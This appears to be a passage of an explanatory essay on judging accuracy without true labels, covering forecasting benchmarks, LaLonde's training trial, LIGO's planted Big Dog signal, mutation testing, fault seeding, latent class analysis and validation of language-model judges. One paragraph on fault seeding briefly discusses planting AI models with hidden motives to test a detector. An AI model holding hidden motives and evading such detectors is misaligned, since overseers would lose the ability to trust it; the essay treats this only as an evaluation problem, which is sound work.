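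Good Judgment also questions where the AI systems' forecasts come from. In an earlier ForecastBench analysis, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. A market price doesn't leak the label, since the traders don't know the outcome either. But a system that copies the price will score about as well as the traders, even if it has no forecasting ability. Copying is fine for a user who can also look up the price, but a score earned that way is a poor guide to how the system will do on questions that nobody trades.

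Someone chooses these questions, even though nobody controls the answers. ForecastBench generates some from templates and takes the rest from prediction platforms, and Good Judgment complains that few resemble what its clients ask. Scores also depend on which questions have resolved. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction have, mostly those with the shortest horizons. A system's score is therefore weak evidence of how well it forecasts the next decade.

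More questions don't always provide more evidence, either. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post about conversations with researchers at the institute, discusses why forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. One explanation is that the questions all depend on the same trend, so many wrong answers may amount to one large mistake.

The post also describes a question that no event can settle, which is whether a Democratic win in 2026 would affect the economy in 2027. If the Democrats win, people can later check whether the 2027 economy was bad. But a bad economy in 2026 could both help the Democrats win and last into 2027, so the outcome would not show whether their win had any effect. Finding that out requires a comparison with what would have happened if they had lost.

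### Testing statistical methods against a job-training trial

A randomised trial makes such a comparison possible. In the 1970s, the National Supported Work demonstration, a US programme, gave training to people with very poor job prospects, including women on welfare, former drug addicts and men who had left school early. The evaluation followed about 6,600 people. The programme had assigned roughly half of them at random to a control group that received no training. Because the assignment was random, the difference in later earnings between the two groups is an estimate of the training's average effect.

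Economists often have no such control group, so they compare people who joined a programme with people who didn't, and use statistics to adjust for the differences between them. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, tested how well this works. He kept the trained participants from a trial, replaced its control group with people from two national surveys, and checked whether standard methods could recover the trial's result.

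Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, give figures that show how hard this was for the men:

| Group of men | Number | Average earnings in 1975, before the training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, from the trial | 297 | $3,070 |
| Control group, from the trial | 425 | $3,030 |
| Survey group matched to Social Security records | 15,922 | $13,650 |
| Survey group of household heads | 2,490 | $19,060 |

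Before anyone had been trained, the men in the surveys earned $10,000 to $16,000 more than the trainees. A method had to remove that gap to reveal an effect of less than $1,000.

With the trial's own control group, all seven of LaLonde's regression methods gave similar estimates, with training raising earnings by about $851 for women and $886 for men. With the survey groups, the estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative, implying that training lowered earnings. The usual checks of model fit did little to identify the better estimates. Methods that modelled enrolment as well as earnings came somewhat closer to the trial's results, but their estimates were imprecise and still varied widely.

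Economists then disagreed, in part, about whether they could have spotted the bad estimates without the trial. Heckman and Hotz argued in 1989 that statistical tests could rule out the worst methods. But as Imbens and Xu point out, economists could not use such tests to choose between methods that fitted the data reasonably well and relied on different assumptions.

Dehejia and Wahba reached a much more favourable conclusion in 1999. They used each man's background to estimate his probability of receiving the training, then compared trained men only with survey respondents who had similar probabilities. Their estimates came close to the trial's. However, they included only men whose 1974 earnings were available, which left 185 of the 297 trained men. The trial's estimate for this smaller group was $1,794, more than twice the original figure. Because they selected the men using only information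 from before the training, the new figure is also a legitimate experimental estimate. Both figures can be right because the average effect can differ between the full group and the smaller one.

Imbens and Xu reanalysed the data and found that several modern methods now give similar answers, as long as the groups being compared contain enough similar people. Agreement between methods doesn't prove them right, since they could all be missing the same difference between trainees and survey respondents. Imbens and Xu therefore also ran a placebo test, as LaLonde had. They used each method to estimate the effect of the training on earnings in 1975, before the men had been trained, so the right answer is zero. The methods generally failed this test, which suggests that their adjustments had not made the groups comparable. Imbens and Xu conclude that such methods can sometimes reproduce a trial's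 result, and that researchers now have better tools for judging when they will.

A placebo test supplies a true label in real data without a trial, because the training can't affect earlier earnings and so its true effect on them is zero. But the test checks for only one kind of error. A method could pass because the groups earned the same in 1975, yet give a wrong answer because their later earnings would have diverged even without the training.

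LaLonde's data have also been public for decades and have become a standard benchmark, so anyone who develops a new method today can know that the target is $1,794. A close estimate is therefore weaker evidence that a method works than it would have been in 1986, because the developer may have tried several versions and kept the one that came closest. And although the benchmark includes thousands of people, it provides only a few average effects to test against, each with some sampling error.

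### Why a trial labels an average and not a person

The effect of training on person i is Y_i(1) − Y_i(0), where Y_i(1) is what the person earns with training and Y_i(0) is what they earn without it. Nobody can observe both. Random assignment makes the trained and untrained groups similar on average, so the difference between their average earnings estimates the average of the individual effects, but not the effect on any one person.

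Even perfect data from a huge trial would not show how training affected each person. Suppose half the people in each group earn $2,000 and the other half earn $6,000. The trial would produce these same results if training had no effect on anyone, or if it raised half the trainees from $2,000 to $6,000 and lowered the other half from $6,000 to $2,000.

An evaluator can therefore use a trial to score a method that estimates an average effect, but not to check whether a tool correctly identified each person who would benefit. If the tool predicts a large benefit for some people and a small one for others, she can compare trained and untrained people within each group and see whether the average effects differ as predicted. Even if they do, the tool could still be wrong about many individuals in both groups.

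An evaluator can avoid this limit with software, because software can be run twice. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tests causal forecasts on Freeciv, a strategy game. The researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on, so they can observe the outcomes with and without the change. The effects they measure are real within the game, but a system that forecasts them well may not do the same for a real economy, since the game's designers wrote all its rules.

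### A false signal in gravitational-wave detectors

If no later event will reveal the labels of the real cases, and no experiment is possible, an evaluator can plant cases of her own among them. She knows the labels of the planted cases from the start, but the people searching for them don't know which cases she planted. This method is a compromise, because the surroundings are real, including any peculiarities that no simulator's author would have thought of, but someone still has to design the planted cases.

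Physicists have done this on a large scale. The LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy look for gravitational waves by measuring tiny changes in the distance between mirrors. On 16 September 2010, a small team secretly moved the mirrors to imitate a wave from two objects spiralling into each other. An automated search flagged the signal within minutes. Researchers nicknamed it the Big Dog because it seemed to come from the direction of the constellation Canis Major.

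The researchers knew that a signal might be planted, but not whether this one was. They analysed it for six months as if it might be real and approved a paper announcing a discovery. In March 2011, at a meeting in California, the team revealed that it had planted the signal.

This tested an algorithm, the detectors, the checks for faulty data and the judgement of hundreds of people who had to decide whether to announce a discovery. To test their judgement, whether the signal was real had to be hidden from them, because they would have had no reason to argue over a signal they knew was false and might have been less careful with one they were sure was real.

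However, one success is too little to estimate the hit rate well. The planted signal was also fairly strong, and its shape came from the same theory of gravity that some of the searches used to decide what to look for, so we can't tell from this test how those searches would have handled a wave of an unexpected shape. Physicists measure sensitivity separately by adding many simulated signals of different strengths, but someone chooses the shapes of those signals too.

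Planted signals let the researchers measure how often they missed a signal, but not how often noise caused a false alarm. To measure false alarms, they needed real noise that they could be sure contained no matching signal, so they shifted one detector's data by several seconds relative to another's. A gravitational wave takes at most about 10 milliseconds to travel between the two American sites, so any match after such a shift must be a coincidence. They estimated that noise would produce a match as strong as the Big Dog no more than about once in 7,000 years. This estimate was valid even though the Big Dog was planted, because it covered only how often noise could imitate such a signal.

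Planting cases can cast doubt on real ones. When LIGO detected its first real gravitational wave in September 2015, the researchers had to make sure that nobody had planted it. They could do so because the project kept records of its injections, and no blind injection was under way.

### How well planted software faults stand in for real ones

Programmers use planted faults to check how good their tests are. A tool makes a small change to a working program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and the programmer checks whether any test fails on the changed program, called a mutant. A tool can make thousands of mutants, each with a construction label for where the change is. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, though, so the label "faulty" is wrong for them and no test could catch them.

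*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (René Just and colleagues, 2014) compared mutants with 357 real faults from five open-source programs. Developers had already found and fixed these faults, so the researchers had both the faulty and the corrected code. They generated about 230,000 mutants of the corrected programs. For each real fault, they checked whether sets of tests that detected it also caught more mutants than sets that didn't.

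This was true for 73% of the real faults. Just and colleagues thought that better kinds of mutant would help with another 10%, and they found no suitable mutant for the remaining 17%. A small edit to one line is a reasonable imitation of a slip, but not of a decision to use the wrong algorithm. The comparison was also limited to real faults that somebody had noticed. Faults that escape everyone for years may resemble mutants even less.

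Later work cast doubt on how much a high mutant score shows. A larger set of tests tends to catch more mutants and more real faults, so the two scores can rise together even if mutants are poor imitations of real faults. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis and colleagues, 2018) compared sets of tests of the same size and found only weak correlations, although sets with very high mutant scores were better at detecting real faults. So a programmer can use mutants to improve her tests, but a small difference in mutant scores is poor evidence that one set will find more real faults than another.

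Planted faults can also be harder to find than real ones. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, found this for faults planted by hand in seven small programs. Automatically generated mutants were closer in difficulty to the real faults, which all came from an eighth program, Space. So an evaluator can't assume that planting faults always makes a method look better than it is.

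### Estimating how many real faults remain

Planted faults can also help estimate how many real faults a search has missed. Suppose an evaluator plants 20 faults in a program and asks a team to search it. The team finds 15 of them, along with 30 real faults. It has found 75% of the planted faults. If it has also found 75% of the real ones, the total number of real faults is

30 / 0.75 = 40,

so 10 remain. This method, known as fault seeding, goes back to the computer scientist Harlan Mills in the early 1970s.

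The evaluator knows the 75% only for the faults she planted. If real faults are harder to find, the same search results imply a different total:

| Share of real faults found | Total real faults | Still in the program |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 33 | About 3 |
| 75%, as for planted faults | 40 | 10 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 25% | 120 | 90 |

If the team finds only half of the real faults, the estimate of 40 is too low by a third, and three times as many faults remain as she thinks. She can't tell from the search results which row is right.

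Chance adds further uncertainty, because finding 15 of only 20 planted faults is compatible with a true hit rate from about 51% to 91%. Even if planted and real faults are equally easy to find, the total number of real faults could then plausibly be anywhere from 33 to 59. If she had planted 200 faults and the team had found 150, the range would narrow to about 37 to 44. But if the team finds only half of the real faults, the total is still 60, and the larger test would make her more confident in an estimate that is too low.

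The calculation also assumes that the 30 faults the team did not plant are all genuine. If 6 are false alarms, the estimate falls to 24 / 0.75 = 32. A software team can usually check a reported fault by making the program fail. An evaluator who flags AI models for hidden motives has no check that simple. If she planted models with hidden motives among the real ones, she could measure how many of the planted models the detector misses, but not how many of its other flags are right.

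Later events can test the estimate. Suppose users report 25 further faults in the year after the program's release, all present during the search. The program then contained at least 55 real faults, so the estimate of 40 was too low. If users report only 5, the estimate might be right, but there might also be 25 more faults that nobody has found yet.

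## Estimating accuracy when no true labels exist

Fault seeding gives the evaluator some labels, because she knows which faults she planted. Without any labels, she can still estimate the total number of faults by having two teams search the program separately. Suppose one team finds 30 real faults, the other finds 20, and 15 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the faults on the first team's list. If it has also found half of all the faults, the program contains 20 / 0.5 = 40 faults.

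*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) describes the same approach for breast cancer, with mammograms and physical examinations as the two searches. The approach assumes that neither search raises false alarms, and that the cancers one search finds are no easier than average for the other to find. Most detectors raise false alarms, so two are not enough to estimate accuracy, but three can be if their errors are independent.

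### Working out accuracy from agreement

Suppose three detectors give yes-or-no verdicts on the same cases. Half of the cases have the property, and each detector is equally accurate on cases with and without it. Once the true answer is fixed, no detector is more likely to be wrong because another one is. If the first two detectors have accuracies p1 and p2, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

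agreement = p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2).

Now let c = 2 × agreement − 1, so that c is 0 for two detectors that agree half the time and 1 for two that always agree. Multiplying out the brackets gives

c12 = (2p1 − 1)(2p2 − 1),

and the other two pairs follow the same pattern. In c12 × c13 / c23, the terms for the second and third detectors cancel and leave (2p1 − 1)². Therefore

2p1 − 1 = √(c12 × c13 / c23).

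The right-hand side contains only agreement rates, which the evaluator can count without any labels. If the detectors are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate, she will see these rates:

| Pair | Agreement | c |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 74% | 0.48 |
| First and third | 66% | 0.32 |
| Second and third | 62% | 0.24 |

The formula gives √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so p1 = 0.9, which is correct.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would make the first detector 10% accurate. Detectors with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree exactly as often as these three, so the evaluator has to assume hers are better than chance. She also needs more cases than she would if she had labels. With 1,000 cases, the standard error of the 90% estimate is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if she could check the verdicts directly.

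### When two of the detectors share errors

Suppose the first two detectors are still 90% and 80% accurate but tend to fail on the same cases, while the third detector's errors remain independent of theirs. The first two are both wrong on 7% of cases instead of the 2% expected by chance, which raises their agreement from 74% to 84%. Now c12 is 0.68, and the formula gives √(0.68 × 0.32 / 0.24) ≈ 0.952 for the first detector, or an accuracy of about 97.6%. The estimate for the second rises from 80% to 85.7%, and the estimate for the third falls from 70% to 66.8%, although the true accuracy of all three is unchanged.

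The evaluator can't discover the mistake from the verdicts, because three independent detectors with accuracies of 97.6%, 85.7% and 66.8% would produce each combination of verdicts just as often as it occurs in these data. The method replaces knowledge of the labels with an assumption about errors, which the evaluator can't test with these data.

Labels inferred this way have the same problem. When the first two detectors agree and the third disagrees, the method assigns a 99% probability that the first two are right, but they are right only 82.5% of the time.

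In the extreme case, where the first two detectors are copies of each other, the formula gives both an accuracy of 100%, whatever their real accuracy, and scores the third by how often it agrees with them. An evaluator could unknowingly include near-copies, such as the Google and Writer models that Kim and colleagues compared.

Less extreme correlations also inflate the estimates. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.391, the average in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, any two of them would agree on about 80.5% of cases, compared with 68% if their errors were independent. The formula would then estimate each judge's accuracy at 89%.

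### From anaesthetists to radiologists

The general version of this method goes back to Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). They wanted to estimate how often individual observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true answer. Statisticians call this kind of method latent class analysis because the true class of each case is latent, or hidden. It does not require the classes to be equally common, and it estimates hit rates and false-alarm rates separately.

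The EM algorithm starts with provisional labels, such as the majority verdicts. It uses them to estimate each observer's error rates, uses those rates to improve the labels, and repeats both steps until the results settle. Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure". In one of their examples, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale. This required estimating 63 rates, and Walter and Irwig warn that such estimates will probably be unstable unless the sample is very large.

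Walter and Irwig's own example is simpler. Three radiologists looked for thickening of the lung lining in chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. All three saw none in 1,513 of the men and all three saw it in 34. From the pattern of verdicts, the method estimated that 5.4% of the men had the condition:

| Radiologist | Estimated false-alarm rate | Estimated share of real cases missed |
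|---|---|---|
| First | 1.1% | 23.5% |
| Second | 3.5% | 35.6% |
| Third | 1.0% | 25.1% |

The second radiologist looks worst on both measures, but Walter and Irwig point out that the first and third may share errors, which would make them look better than they are and the second look worse. Three observers are too few to tell which explanation is right. The estimates are also imprecise because only about 90 of the men would have had the condition; the standard error for the first radiologist's miss rate is 11.2 percentage points.

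### Two tuberculosis tests in two populations

An evaluator with only two detectors can sometimes use a second population instead of a third detector. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed this with two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. They used results from a US school district, where the disease was rare, and a sanatorium, where it was common:

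| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

Each population provides three independent numbers, because the fourth follows from the total. The two populations together provide six numbers for six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the share of infected people in each population. The calculation assumes that the tests err independently and that their error rates are the same in both populations. It also requires the share of infected people to differ between the populations. Hui and Walter estimated the two shares at 2.7% and 71.7%.

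Hui and Walter could check part of the result. In 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test missed 3.3%. The method had estimated 3.4% and 3.1%. This is encouraging, although the confirmed cases came from the same sanatorium study as half of the data and could not be used to check the false-alarm rates. The match is also a little surprising, because Hui and Walter consider the independence assumption reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of theirs were skin tests.

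A much simpler method worked almost as well here. It treats the Mantoux test as perfect, then estimates the Tine test's false alarm rate in the school district and its miss rate in the sanatorium. This gave 1.7% and 3.4%, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% from the full model. It works because hardly anyone in the school district was ill and most people in the sanatorium were. Hui and Walter's method is more useful when no such extreme populations exist.

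Error rates may well differ between populations, however, as the planet detector's did when the negative cases changed.

### What extra detectors can and cannot test

Walter and Irwig count how much information each additional observer provides. Every detector has two unknown error rates, and the share of positive cases is also unknown, so R detectors in one population have 2R + 1 unknowns. Their verdicts can form 2^R patterns, which give 2^R − 1 independent numbers:

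| Detectors | Unknown rates | Independent numbers in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Three detectors provide just enough information for the estimates, with none left to test the assumptions. With a fourth detector, the evaluator has six more numbers than the estimates require, so she can check whether the independent-error model fits. Using three detectors in two populations also provides six extra numbers, if she assumes that each detector's error rates are the same in both populations.

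Suppose a fourth detector is 75% accurate and its errors are independent of the other detectors' errors. The evaluator can now estimate the first detector's accuracy from different groups of three. The first, third and fourth together give 90%, while the first, second and third give 97.6%. These estimates conflict, so at least one pair must share errors, but the evaluator can't tell which. The same verdicts could occur if the first two detectors were independent and the third and fourth shared errors instead, in which case the first detector would be 97.6% accurate. With a fifth independent detector, the evaluator could identify the pair, provided that only one pair shared errors.

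Adding more detectors will not expose an error that they all share. Suppose every detector in a test of AI-generated pictures responds only to the file format, which matches the truth in 80% of cases. If each detector reads the format correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the model will fit perfectly and estimate their accuracy at 90%, because the hidden class that explains their agreement is the file format. Their true accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%.

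Walter and Irwig add that the test of fit may have little power to detect shared errors, and that a poor fit can have other causes. The evaluator could include the correlations in the model, but that adds unknowns. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, found that the data contained too little information to give their extended model a unique solution without further restrictions. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (2024) therefore recommends using knowledge of how the tests work to decide in advance which ones are likely to share errors. For example, two tests may share errors because they measure the same substance in the blood.

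Shared errors can also arise because some cases are hard for everyone. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends Dawid and Skene's model with properties of each item, including its difficulty. This can explain why annotators make errors on the same items, but it would not help if they all held the same false belief.

The assumption that errors are independent is not always wrong. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* (2013), a study of ways to identify a gene variant, checked for correlated errors and found no convincing evidence of them. But independence is a poor starting assumption for AI models trained on similar data, because measurements show that their errors are correlated.

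A small labelled sample is a more direct check. If the evaluator can obtain true labels for 200 randomly chosen cases, a detector that is 90% accurate should get about 180 right, with a standard error of about 4, while one that is 97.6% accurate should get about 195. A count near 180 would be good evidence against the inflated estimate, even if the detectors all shared the same errors.

### Questioning a judge instead of checking its answers

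Language models now often act as judges of other models' output, including in languages and subjects where labels are scarce. De Wynter (2026), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, proposes to test a single judge by challenging it. The method needs a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria, and a rule for combining the answers into a label. It then works as follows:

1. The judge receives an item and produces a second item that it claims has the same label.
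2. A verifier chooses one of two challenges at random. One checks whether the parts of the two items meet the criteria in the same way, and the other whether the two items get the same answers on the whole rubric.
3. If the judge fails, it fails on that item. Otherwise the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The share of items on which the judge passes every round measures how far to trust it.

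De Wynter claims that a judge without the relevant knowledge survives r rounds with probability (1/4)^r, or about 1.6% for three rounds. That seems too low, because De Wynter also says that a cheating judge can prepare an item that passes one of the two challenges. Since the verifier picks each challenge half the time, such a judge should survive one round at least 50% of the time and three rounds at least 12.5% of the time.

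A second difficulty is that both challenges compare answers to the criteria, and neither checks whether the judge combines them into the right label. The experiments show how much this can matter. The first two judges below labelled strings of zeros and ones, and the third decided whether chatbot replies in West Frisian were acceptable:

| Judge | Rubric | Items passed | Accuracy against known labels |
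|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Familiar | 100% | 62.2% |
| Decision tree | Unfamiliar | 4.8% | 54.2% |
| o3-mini | Familiar | 81.3% | 99.8% |
| o3-mini | Unfamiliar | 28.0% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4.1, in West Frisian | Familiar | 86–88% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1, in West Frisian | Unfamiliar | About 1% | 51.5% |

The pass rate clearly separates familiar rubrics from unfamiliar ones. But the decision tree passed every time while getting only 62.2% of the labels right, where guessing would get 50%. De Wynter suggests that a judge with a high pass rate and low accuracy is probably uninformed, but someone without labels would see only the tree's perfect pass rate.

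In the West Frisian test, GPT-4.1 was both the judge and the verifier, with different prompts. De Wynter argues that this is not circular because the tasks differ, but a misunderstanding of Frisian grammar could affect both. De Wynter had also chosen the prompts using labelled examples, so this test of a label-free method depended partly on labels.

The guarantee also depends on the rubric. The proof assumes that the rubric and the combining rule determine the true label, and de Wynter warns that confidence in the result may be misplaced if either is badly defined. *The No-Data Algorithm* (2025), de Wynter's informal account of the method, adds that the method establishes trust in a prompt rather than in the model. Someone who changes the prompt would have to run the challenges again.

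### Judges and raters who reasonably disagree

Some questions, such as whether a comment is toxic, have no single right answer, so there is no correct label for a judge to find. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when evaluators still reduce several people's ratings to one label and score judges against it.

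Ratings can differ for three reasons. People may interpret the item differently, they may make careless mistakes, or they may find several answers reasonable and have to pick one. The third can distort a comparison even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose 60 of 100 raters think "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable answers for a comment, and the other 40 accept only "not toxic". If the 60 pick "toxic" when forced to choose, the majority label is "toxic". A judge that picks "not toxic" will then count as wrong, even if it agrees with most raters that both answers are reasonable.

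Guerdan and colleagues instead have raters mark every answer they consider reasonable, and compare the judge's answers with the resulting range of opinion. They tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity. The judge selected by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by their approach.

The approach does not require a single correct label, but it still requires human ratings. The model also assumes that all raters are equally prone to careless mistakes on a given item, and that raters who find the same answers reasonable choose between them in the same way. If these assumptions hold, an evaluator can learn how well a judge reflects the raters' views, but not whether the raters are right.
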